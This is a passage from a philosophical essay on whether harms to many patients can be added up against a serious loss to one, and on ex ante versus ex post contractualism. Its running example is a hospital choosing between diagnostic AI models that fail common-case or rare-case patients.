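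A utilitarian would sometimes do more for rare-case patients than these critics would. The critics would also require accuracy on common cases to stay above a baseline chosen in advance. If the hospital set that baseline at A's 95%, it could not install B, which is less accurate on common cases, even when B would do far less harm.

The real disagreement is over cases where A still does less total harm once the harms are counted properly. Suppose that missing the rare condition is 100 times as bad as a common error. If 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have the condition, a utilitarian chooses B by a wide margin. If only one does, B would raise her chance of a correct diagnosis from 20% to 70% but cause about 100 extra errors on common cases, so the utilitarian chooses A. This patient has as much to lose as each of the 100 had. The utilitarian says her loss counts in full but is outweighed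 by the smaller losses of many other people. Critics doubt that these smaller losses, each borne by a different person, can be added together to outweigh hers.

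## Can benefits to many patients outweigh a serious loss to one?

Utilitarians add up losses across patients. Critics reply that no single person suffers the total of the smaller losses. Many philosophers find this reply compelling, but they disagree about what a hospital should do instead.

### One life and many lives

A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation now in return for years of relief. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999; first published 1971), argues that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, so that gains to some people make up for losses to others. He objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The patient who has the operation also gets the relief, but a patient who goes undiagnosed for the sake of others gets nothing in return.

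Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Henning places him among the critics who deny that benefits to several people can add up to a greater overall good. Thomas Nagel, whom Voorhoeve quotes, took a milder view. He distinguished a method that combines everybody's interests from one that stays close to each individual's point of view. He thought that both treat people as equals and that a plausible morality would draw on both. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka traces Rawls, Nagel and T. M. Scanlon's dislike of adding up benefits across people to their shared belief that moral principles must be justified to each individual.

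The separateness of persons objection refutes the argument that benefits and losses can be added up across people because a society is like a single person with good days and bad days. It does not refute other arguments for adding them up, such as Harsanyi's, which relies on what a rational person would choose without knowing her place in society. The objection also cannot mean that nobody may ever lose out for the benefit of others, since models A and B each fail somebody.

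### Whether numbers count

John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), took the objection further than almost anyone. He imagines having a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think he should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

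When someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek has him ask, "Worse for whom?" Five deaths would be worse for each of the five, but not for David, and none of the five would lose more than he would. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about people's deaths because of what each person loses, so he does not add the five people's losses together.

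Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging the five. He infers that another owner could also choose to give it to David, and so has no duty to give it to the five.

Most people think that someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit denies that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, may therefore save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. The permission belongs to the person who would bear the loss. A hospital is in the bystander's position, so it cannot defend a choice by pointing out that a patient would be allowed to put herself first.

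Parfit also rejects the charge that saving the larger group shows unequal concern. "Each counts for one," he writes. "That is why more count for more." He then defends the idea of a total. Taurek had said that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit agrees but thinks this is irrelevant, because one person can judge that fifty headaches would be worse for her than a single migraine, even though she never has them all at once. If a sum of suffering makes sense within one life, he argues, it makes sense across fifty lives. This shows that the total is meaningful, though Rawls could still deny that it should decide what we do.

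Another argument for saving more people is meant to work without adding up their claims. Suppose a doctor who can save either Ann or Ben plans to toss a coin, then learns that she could save Carla along with Ben. If she still tosses the coin, Carla's presence makes no difference, although Carla has as much to lose as the others. The argument is that the doctor should instead let Ben's claim balance Ann's and let Carla's break the tie. Frances Kamm, in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), re-examines arguments of this kind, which she and Scanlon had both given. Otsuka objects that Carla's claim decides the matter only in combination with Ben's, because on its own it would tie with Ann's. He may be right that this is a modest form of adding up. But a doctor who ignored Carla would struggle to explain to her how she had counted as much as everyone else.

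### Justifying a choice to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) describes a natural way to apply this test. For each option, we find the person with the largest complaint against it, and then we choose the option for which that complaint is smallest. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million people with small complaints cannot pool them.

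In Scanlon's best-known example, which Muñoz-Dardé quotes, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. If he waited an hour for the match to end, his injury would get no worse, but the shocks would continue. Most people think the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers it has. Scanlon's test gives the same answer, because no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football.

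A medical parallel is easy to construct. Suppose an AI system decides which patients need a second scan. One setting would spare a million patients a needless repeat, but it would also cause the system to miss one patient's disease, and she would die. Suppose too that a death is as bad as 100,000 needless scans. The setting then prevents ten times as much harm as it causes:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \;>\; 1 \times 100{,}000$$

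A utilitarian would use the setting. Under Scanlon's test, the hospital must compare the patient who would die with each of the other patients individually, and none of them faces anything worse than an unnecessary scan. The hospital should therefore leave the setting off, even if using it would spare a billion people an unnecessary scan.

This answer assumes that a repeat scan is a small burden for everyone who has one. If the scans used X-rays, and one in 100,000 eventually caused a fatal cancer, the setting would prevent ten deaths and cause one. Voorhoeve makes the same point about colds, which are usually trivial but occasionally lead to a life-threatening lung infection. The example also treats the patient's death as certain and sets aside whether it matters that nobody could identify her beforehand.

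Scanlon's test has trouble when the number of people affected seems to matter. If one person will die under one option and five under the other, the largest complaints are equal, and he needs the tie-breaking argument to favour the five. That argument doesn't help when the harms differ slightly. A hospital that compared only the largest complaints would have to save one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang, 2024, *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*). *On being justifiable to others* (Bourguignon et al., 2025) concludes that Scanlon's followers might want to abandon the rule that only individuals' separate reasons count.

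### Letting only serious claims add up

Limited aggregation is a compromise that allows claims to be added up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim opposed to it. Kamm developed a view of this type in the 1990s, and the best-known version is in Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014).

Voorhoeve imagines a health manager who can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or protect a larger number of people from something less serious. If the others face paraplegia, he thinks the manager should protect them, provided there are enough of them. If they face a day's mild headache, he thinks the manager should save the young adult, however many of them there are. A utilitarian would help the larger group in both cases, given enough people, and someone who always put the worst-off person first would save the young adult in both.

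The rule can be written with $s_i$ for the strength of person $i$'s claim and $s^*$ for the strongest claim on the other side. Person $i$'s claim counts only if

$$s_i \ge t\, s^*$$

where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The manager then adds up the claims that count and chooses the option with the larger total. Voorhoeve does not give $t$ a number. To decide whether a claim counts, he asks whether its holder could permissibly put herself first. Someone facing paraplegia may use her own medicine on herself, even if a stranger will die without it. Someone facing a headache may not. He thus starts from the same permission as Taurek, but uses it only to decide which claims to add. A patient could hardly let a stranger die to avoid a repeat scan, so the million scans do not count and the hospital should leave the setting off.

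John Halstead objects that philosophers tailored this rule to fit the cases. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles always draw some support from the judgements they explain, and that his threshold has an independent basis in how much self-concern morality allows. That basis is real but imprecise, because people disagree about what someone may refuse to give up to save a stranger's life. Taurek noticed that they disagree even about an arm. According to Voorhoeve, Kamm does not think paraplegia is always serious enough to count against a death.

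Another critic, Daniel Hausman, points out that public health systems treat minor ailments while people are dying of serious ones, and that few people protest. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes have grave complications, and that people may pay more into a system that covers minor ailments. When minor and serious ailments did compete for funding, in Oregon in 1990, officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis, which outraged the public.

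### From a death to a headache in small steps

Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that nobody can draw such a line. He reasons that some number of severe mutilations would surely be worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries would be worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step holds, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

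One way to reject the argument is to deny a step in the chain, by holding that some harm is worse than any number of the harms just below it. Norcross asks whether anyone believes that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. He finds a break lower in the chain even less plausible. The other way is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. He thinks this principle is much more certain than any judgement about headaches.

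But Norcross's argument is aimed at people who judge acts entirely by how good or bad the outcomes are. Others can accept Parfit's earlier suggestion that the urgency of a person's claim does not always match the badness of the outcome. A hospital could agree that a million needless scans are worse in total than one death, and still hold that it owes more to the patient who would die than to anyone facing a scan. This avoids Norcross's conclusion, but the hospital's priorities can then form a cycle, in which it would prevent paraplegias rather than a death, lost fingers rather than the paraplegias, and the death rather than the lost fingers.

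Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys, yet few people think the government must impose one. However, drivers who enjoy the faster roads also share the danger, whereas football viewers are in no danger of taking Jones's place. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a further argument that does involve shared danger. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. But it also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. If both comparisons are right, one death is better than five million headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why a group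 should avoid a combination of risks that are each worth taking for the person who runs them.

### More than two groups

Limited aggregation is most convincing when two groups compete and everyone within each group faces the same loss. Voorhoeve considers a case with three options, which critics have used against him. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a finger is too small a loss to count against a death. Under limited aggregation, a manager who can prevent either the paraplegias or the lost fingers should save the fingers. If saving the one life becomes a third option, the fingers stop counting and she should prevent the paraplegias, so adding an option she will not take reverses her choice between the other two.

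Voorhoeve replies with an everyday example. You have a spare room and may decline to take in an asylum seeker, since doing so would be generous but not required. Then a friend to whom you once promised a stay asks to come. You may no longer keep the room empty just for your privacy, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of your friend. The promise affects your choice between the other two options even if you don't keep it. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempts to defend circular choices fail. Voorhoeve's example does show that such reversals are not always irrational. Still, a hospital might find it hard to explain why it changed its choice between two models because of a third that it never meant to buy.

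A related problem arises when people on the same side face different losses. Patrick Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that the view breaks plausible rules of consistency. Suppose one side has a patient who may die and a thousand who may each lose a finger, while the other side has patients who may become paraplegic and also a thousand who may each lose a finger. If a claim counts only when it is serious compared with the strongest claim opposing it, the lost fingers on the first side count because the strongest opposing claim is paraplegia, but the same losses on the second side don't count because the strongest opposing claim is death.

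Measuring every claim against the strongest one on either side would remove this inequality, but a group could then lose because one of its members had more at stake than before. A billion lost fingers would still outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. But if one death were added to the side with the fingers, the fingers would no longer count, and the thousand cases of paraplegia would outweigh the death alone.

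Kirsten Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin in *The relevance view* and develops the defence further in a thesis (Mann, 2026). Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, concludes that no version of the view works with more than two groups. He urges Scanlon's followers to prefer a theory they can apply more widely, even if it cannot justify rescuing Jones. Hart, in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, adds that existing versions have trouble letting a small benefit settle an otherwise even choice. These difficulties are serious for a hospital, because a real diagnostic model's errors range from harmless to fatal among both common-case and rare-case patients.

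### Extra weight for the worse off

The priority view avoids these difficulties because it counts every benefit. It gives limited extra weight to the worse off, and its supporters still add up the weighted benefits. In the repeat-scan example, suppose this extra weight makes the patient's death count as much as 500,000 scans instead of 100,000. A hospital that held the priority view would still use the setting. If her death counted as much as two million scans, the hospital would leave the setting off unless the setting could spare more people a scan, say three million. Voorhoeve therefore groups the priority view with utilitarianism, since on both views enough headaches can outweigh a life.

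The person who stands to lose the most is not always the worst off. Parfit asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. The single person would lose more, but without help she would end up no worse off than the others. He adds that past suffering matters in judging who is worst off, because we should consider whole lives. Past suffering therefore gives some rare-case patients a stronger claim than the harm of the next error suggests. A patient who has spent years ill without a diagnosis may already be much worse off than someone who fell ill last week.

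### Bringing these arguments to algorithms

Mougan and Brand (2023) apply this debate to the measures that developers use to judge whether a model is fair. In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, they argue that most of these measures are utilitarian and neglect duties to individuals. They draw on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that things are good only for somebody, so a benefit to one person plus a benefit to another need not be good for anyone. Her position is close to Taurek's. On her view, a hospital should prefer a model that is better for everyone, but neither A nor B is. Comparing error rates between groups is open to the same objection, because each group's rate is itself an average over separate people.

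In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine statistical parity, a measure that requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate in different social groups. They complain that researchers usually defend such measures by their mathematical properties and rarely explain the moral assumptions behind them. They too draw on Rawls, but for his account of how society shapes people's abilities, and they do not discuss whether losses to different people can be added up.

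### Equal harms and unequal numbers

The views differ on the repeat scans, but they mostly lead to the same choice between models A and B when every error does the same harm and the patients are otherwise equally well off. Model A spares 99 common-case patients an error, compared with 50 rare-case patients for model B.

| View | Use the setting that avoids repeat scans? | Which model, if all harms are equal? |
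|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | A |
| Priority view | Yes, unless priority makes the death count more than ten times as much | A |
| Scanlon's test | No | A, with the tie-breaking argument |
| Limited aggregation | No | A |
| Taurek | No | Toss a coin |

Under limited aggregation, all 149 claims count because they are equally strong, so the choice favors the 99 common-case patients. Someone who follows the tie-breaking argument can match 50 of those patients with the 50 rare-case patients and let the remaining 49 decide. Only Taurek would give the rare-case patients an even chance, which would lead to about 25 more errors on average than if the hospital chose A. He would give any smaller group the same chance, whether or not its members' cases were rare.

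The priority view can favour B even when each error does the same harm, but only if the rare-case patients are already so badly off that an error for one of them counts about twice as much. Otherwise, the strongest reason to protect them is how much they stand to lose. In the earlier example, a utilitarian would not give up model A for the sake of a single patient in 10,000. If she may die and a common error means a few days of unnecessary treatment, someone who accepts limited aggregation would choose B. If a common error could cost a patient her leg, that patient's claim is probably serious enough to count, and the same person may choose A.

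The same reasoning works against rare-case patients who have only a harmless rash, since treating any number of rashes could not outweigh saving the life of one common-case patient. Objections to adding up benefits across patients therefore protect rare-case patients only when each stands to lose much more than each patient on the other side.

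## Does it matter that nobody knows in advance whom the system will fail?

In the repeat-scan example, one patient was certain to die if the hospital used the new setting. Hospitals rarely have that certainty. When they install a diagnostic system, they expect it to fail some patients but can't say which, and each patient seems to face only a small risk. The system's defenders can therefore argue that if every patient's chance of a correct diagnosis goes up, each of them has a reason to accept the system, including those it later fails.

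The argument relies on ex ante complaints, which are objections measured by the risk a person faces before the outcome is known. Its critics rely on ex post complaints, which are measured by the harm a person ends up suffering. Most people on both sides are contractualists, who follow Scanlon in asking whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. They disagree about whether to justify the act to people based on their situation before the outcome or after it.

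### Frick's three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) gives the best-known version of the ex ante defence. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, whose genes are known to make it ineffective and whom doctors can already name.

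About 1,000 children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3, but Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the argument with a girl called Ann, for whom a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her a 0.999 chance of full health, for an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and would do the same for any other child in her position. Since the children's interests never conflict, the same reasoning supports giving vaccine 2 to all one million of them. If a child died, the doctors could tell the parents that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 leaves to die.

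With vaccine 2, the doctors know that someone will die but not who, whereas with vaccine 3, as Frick puts it, "there is someone whom we know will die". Frick looks at the chances each actual child has, unlike Harsanyi, whose chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. Frick can therefore object to vaccine 3 on behalf of the 1,000.

### The reply that somebody will certainly be harmed

If a million children each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of death, at least one of them will almost certainly die. Ex post contractualists think this matters even if nobody can know in advance which child it will be.

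Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) retells Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's case against the ex ante view, which weighs each person's prospects before the outcome is known. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only one villager can find the mine beforehand, but going out in bad weather will give her pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for her. Because each labourer has only a 1% risk of being injured, each one's expected burden is a tenth of hers. On the ex ante view, the villager may therefore stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is plainly wrong. Not knowing who the victim will be doesn't change how much that person loses.

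Frick replies with the case of Clara, a girl who is the only child to take the risky vaccine. She takes it for good reasons and dies. He argues that she has no complaint against the choice, and that it would be odd if she acquired one merely because many other children took the same risk. He suspects his opponents of adding up the complaints of different possible victims, when contractualists are supposed to consider each person's complaint separately.

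The ex post view also seems to forbid too much. If we must always minimize the largest loss to any one person, doctors must give vaccine 1 to everybody and leave a million children on crutches, and governments must ban air travel and large building projects, since these will eventually kill someone. The problem is less severe in medicine, because patients also die of missed diagnoses without AI. If somebody will die whichever option a hospital chooses, the largest complaints are equal, and the hospital can choose by the number of deaths.

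But Rüger shows that the ex ante view can permit worse harm than the labourer's injury. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will fire either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where cracking glass will disfigure the hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist should save her, because each of the others would lose only half a point. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Her expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, he should therefore shoot the person in the ordinary box.

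One hostage dies so that the other 25 can avoid a modest injury, and the only change is that nobody can see in. With 20 hostages instead of 26, the ex ante view would give the opposite answer, even though the injuries would be the same. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view allows the adding up of different people's harms that contractualists set out to avoid.

Frick considers a vaccine that will not work for some children, whom doctors could identify only by an expensive test. He thinks doctors may give the vaccine without running the test, given justifiable limits on what they spend. Rüger raises a related worry by imagining that doctors have run such a test and then lost the list of names in a computer failure. It is hard to believe that losing the list makes the vaccine acceptable. The same worry applies to a hospital that finds its system easier to defend because it never checked which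 patients the system fails. Frick's reference to justifiable limits would rule out skipping a cheap check, but the worry remains when the check is expensive.

### Dust, Wheel and Guns

In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) devised a sequence of cases to find out what matters in disputes like these, and Steuwer retells and extends it. In these cases, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can save millions in one of two ways. If it chooses the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The second puts forty million Californians at risk, in a way that varies by case.

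| Case | The danger in California | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one person at random | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each person has a separate gun overhead with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

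A Californian who knows nothing about her genes would estimate her own risk of death at one in forty million in every case. If that risk is what matters, her complaint is trivial compared with the loss of a leg, and the government should let the harm fall on California each time. Few people accept this in Dust, where one person is sure to die. Otsuka would spare the Californians in Wheel as well.

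Guns is harder for him, because there may be no victim. The figure of 63% comes from

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{40{,}000{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

There is also a 26% chance of at least two deaths and an 8% chance of at least three. An ex post contractualist could discount the first victim's complaint to 63% of a death, the second's to 26%, the third's to 8%, and so on. The discounted complaints add up to exactly one death, the same as in Wheel.

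Steuwer added Gas to show that this repair fails. Everyone in California lives or dies together, so even the worst-off person's complaint is only a forty-millionth of a death. To treat Gas like Wheel, the ex post contractualist must add up forty million tiny complaints and weigh the total against Bob's leg. She then has difficulty explaining why the annoyance of millions of football viewers should not outweigh Jones's electric shocks. If she refuses to add the complaints up, she must treat Gas as much less serious than Wheel, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

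Another of his cases concerns who makes the decision. Every Californian will lose a finger to a pollutant unless someone releases a chemical that gives each person a one in forty million chance of dying. On the ex post view, the state may not release the chemical, because a death is likely. But Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents and only a 1% chance of a death, so the county may release it there. If every county does this, all forty million people face the risk that the state was not allowed to impose. By the same logic, a developer might be unable to justify selling a diagnostic system to a whole country, even though each hospital could justify buying it.

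### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer proposes a third view, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism. It measures complaints before the outcome, as Frick does, but uses the chances that exist in the world and ignores uncertainty that comes only from our lack of information.

In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" is the same person whatever the government does. If the government releases the dust, she is certain to die, so she has a full complaint against it, which outweighs Bob's complaint about his leg. In Wheel, no particular Californian is fixed as the victim before the ball drops. It could hit any of them, and each really does have an excellent chance of surviving, so each has only a heavily discounted complaint, and the government may choose California. The same goes for Guns and Gas.

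Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless. The government can truthfully tell a luckless victim, but not a doomed one, that she could easily have lived. He illustrates the difference with a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Bomber crews on a Pacific island had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. An alternative plan would have sent out half the planes with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other crews stayed safe. This would have raised the average chance of survival to 50%, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the objection to sending particular men to certain death would remain even if nobody knew which planes were short of fuel. He may be right, though an airman choosing between the plans before lots were drawn might well have preferred the second.

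A medical case is more persuasive. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but she doesn't know who has which, and she must give both the same treatment. Any treatment that works better against one disease helps one patient and disadvantages the other. Their interests only appear to coincide because, on the evidence, each has a fifty-fifty chance of having either disease. Steuwer says the doctor should not deceive herself into thinking there is no conflict.

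Steuwer's view also has odd results. Suppose two vaccines harm people at the same low rate, one through random mutations and the other through a reaction in people with a particular genotype. Steuwer accepts that the second is harder to justify, since its victims are doomed. Frick denies that this difference matters morally, and Rüger doubts that objective chances even exist. If physics fixes every event in advance, everyone who ever suffers harm was doomed. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level of description. The positions of all the particles might settle how a coin will land, but nobody can choose to toss it with exactly the force that produces a given result. For people deciding what to do, a coin toss or a road accident is still a matter of chance, while a lethal allergic reaction is much less so.

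Steuwer would still save Bob's leg even if the wheel dropped ten balls and killed ten people, because each Californian's risk would still be only one in four million. He admits that many people find this hard to accept. He defends it by comparing it to individual rights, which most of his opponents agree can rule out a better outcome until the loss becomes very great.

### What a fixed model has already settled

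Steuwer's distinction can be applied to diagnostic AI, though his own examples are vaccines and comets. Developers often fix a model's parameters after training, and many such models then always give the same answer for the same findings. Suppose a patient has a rare genotype that makes her disease look like a common one, and the model diagnoses the common one. She is in the position of the victim in Dust. Before the consultation starts, the model and her findings already determine that its answer will be wrong, though neither she nor her doctor knows this. The hospital's overall accuracy of 94% describes its patients as a group, not her chance of a right answer.

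Other errors are more like Wheel or Guns. A patient may move during a scan and blur the image. Some language models pick their words partly at random, so the same patient might get the right answer one day and the wrong one the next. A faulty software update that could disable the system for everybody is more like Gas.

This application does not in itself favour rare-case patients, because a fixed model's errors about people with common conditions are also settled in advance. The 99 common-case patients whom only model B would fail may be just as certain to be failed by it as the 50 rare-case patients are by model A. On Steuwer's view, the hospital can no longer tell the 50 that they accepted a tiny risk like everyone else. Patients on both sides regain their full complaints, and the hospital must again compare how much each of them stands to lose.

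When the hospital installed its early-warning system, the young woman who later took Bactrim had not yet taken it, and whether she ever would may have been a matter of chance. At that point there was perhaps only a risk that the system would fail her. Once her lungs were failing, the system was certain to miss her reaction to the drug because it could not recognise it.

Critics objected that the ex ante view would allow painful medical experiments on a few people chosen at random, because such a scheme might improve everybody's prospects. Frick answers that each step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is taken, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling person already strapped to the table. Steuwer adopts the same rule. For medical AI, it implies that a patient's good prospects when the system was installed do not settle whether staff may keep relying on it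 once she is ill and the evidence suggests that her case is unusual.

### Known patients and expected ones

People often care more about a victim they can identify, but whether they should is a separate question. Frick considers a miner trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead pay for safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Those measures would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue the trapped miner, because that miner faces almost certain death and the safety measures would lower each other miner's risk by only two percentage points.

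Rüger points out that an ex post contractualist need not disagree. The chance that at least two of the 100 miners would die because of the rescue is only about 60%, so the contractualist could discount their complaints too.

If there were a million other miners, the safety measures would save 20,000 lives, but Frick's reasoning would still favour the rescue. He concedes that this goes too far and that contractualists must then also consider how much well-being is at stake overall. Rüger finds this unsatisfactory, because a theory that has to be supplemented whenever its answers look wrong contributes little itself. A hospital choosing between a costly investigation for one desperately ill patient and a better model for thousands of future patients faces much the same problem.

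Steuwer thinks it matters whether a victim's fate is already settled, not whether anyone can name her. He can therefore sometimes favour people whom nobody can yet identify. In a case adapted from Caspar Hare, a rescuer who goes north will save one person for certain. If she goes south, a coin toss will decide which of two other people she saves. Steuwer would send her south. Going north would deprive each of those two people of a 50% chance of living, a loss serious enough that the two losses can be added together. It would also distribute the chances of survival less equally.

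Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, asks what to do when it is uncertain whether there is a victim. Someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers once at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way. Zameska argues for destroying the box. If somebody is inside, both choices are justifiable, because the two people have equally strong claims. If the box is empty, firing the revolver would endanger a person without protecting anyone.

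This argument could count against patients with the very rarest conditions. A hospital with 10,000 patients can't be sure that any of them has a condition that affects one person in 10,000, so it would have reason to prioritize the equal claims of patients it knows exist. A developer who serves a whole country can be sure that such patients exist, so this reason doesn't apply. Zameska also admits that if the box had a one in six chance of holding a hundred people, the same priority would seem to require destroying it to spare one person a single shot. Zameska calls this extremely implausible and allows that it may be an objection to contractualism itself.

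### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the two main views. He judges from the ex post standpoint, when everyone knows who was harmed, but lets people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. If a man plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger can object to the risk whether or not the gun fires, and also to the shot if it does.

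In the vaccine case, this means comparing two combined complaints. A child who gets vaccine 1 can object to her paralysed leg and to having faced a 100% risk of it. A child who dies after getting vaccine 2 can object to her death and to having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying. If risks count heavily enough, the first complaint is stronger and doctors should choose vaccine 2, as Frick says.

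Ann's figures show how heavily. Paralysis costs her 2 and death costs her 10. Let the complaint about a risk be $k$ times its expected harm. Vaccine 2 wins if

$$2 + 2k > 10 + 0.01k$$

which requires $k$ to be above about 4. A risk would have to count for more than four times the harm it leads one to expect, on top of the harm itself. That is a lot of weight for a risk of paralysis in a child who is also complaining about being paralysed, and it comes close to counting the same loss twice.

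Suikkanen does not specify how strong these complaints are. He presents this as an advantage, since some version of his view will match the right answers, whatever they are. But a hospital that doesn't already know the right answer would learn little from a theory that can be adjusted to fit any answer.

### Paying the people who are harmed

Compensation is another way to test these theories. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses Rahul Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He loses his left arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury.

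Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. Airlines could pay that sum to each person the debris hits, or they could pay everyone under a flight path 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. With ten injuries expected, both schemes would cost about $5 million and give each person under the flight path the same expected payment, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, she would have to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already received his dollar.

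Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that people have a general duty to help an injured man. Endörfer answers that if this duty is generous enough to restore Jeb's position, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of being less restrictive. If the duty covers only emergency care, he argues, the charge of callousness remains. Defenders can also reply that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. That is surely true when the advance payment is 50 cents, but Endörfer points out that people would prefer the payment if it were large enough. The larger payment might cost far more in total, but contractualists are not supposed to add up small costs to many payers.

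On the ex post view, compensation can make a risky practice acceptable because it reduces the harmed person's loss. This makes the view less restrictive than its critics say, except where the harm is death, which no payment can undo. Endörfer accepts that in such cases society may have to move the flight paths or take far more precautions. A hospital would act objectionably if it passed on the savings from an AI system as slightly lower bills for everyone and offered nothing further to the patients the system harms.

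### Does the system lower anyone's prospects?

Suppose the hospital's doctors, working without AI, are right about 90% of its 9,900 common cases and 40% of its 100 rare ones. Model A is right about 95% and 20%. For a patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to, the model raises the chance of a correct answer from 89.5% to 94.25%. The same is true for every undiagnosed patient, so on Frick's view each of them has reason to accept the model. But for the 100 patients with the rare condition, the model halves the chance of a correct answer.

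Some patients will know in advance that the system is likely to fail them. A hospital may use AI to read the scans of a woman who already has a diagnosis, or to warn of a crisis, and her condition may cause errors. If her chance of a correct answer falls from 40% to 20% as a result, she can know beforehand that the system makes her worse off. The ex ante defence then fails, because it depends on every patient's prospects improving. Her position is close to that of the children who could never benefit from vaccine 3.

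A hospital can ask whether the system lowers anyone's prospects, given the facts about that person. Frick would count only facts that somebody knows or could find out at reasonable cost. Steuwer would also count a genotype that nobody has tested for.

If the doctors would have recognised fewer than 20% of the rare cases, those patients could not object that installing model A had worsened their prospects. They could still ask why the hospital did not choose model B, but their claims compete with those of the common-case patients, who do better with A.

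A hospital may still be justified in using a system that gives some patients worse prospects, but it cannot answer their complaints by citing the average. It must either show that other patients have stronger claims or keep the old arrangements for the people who did better under them.

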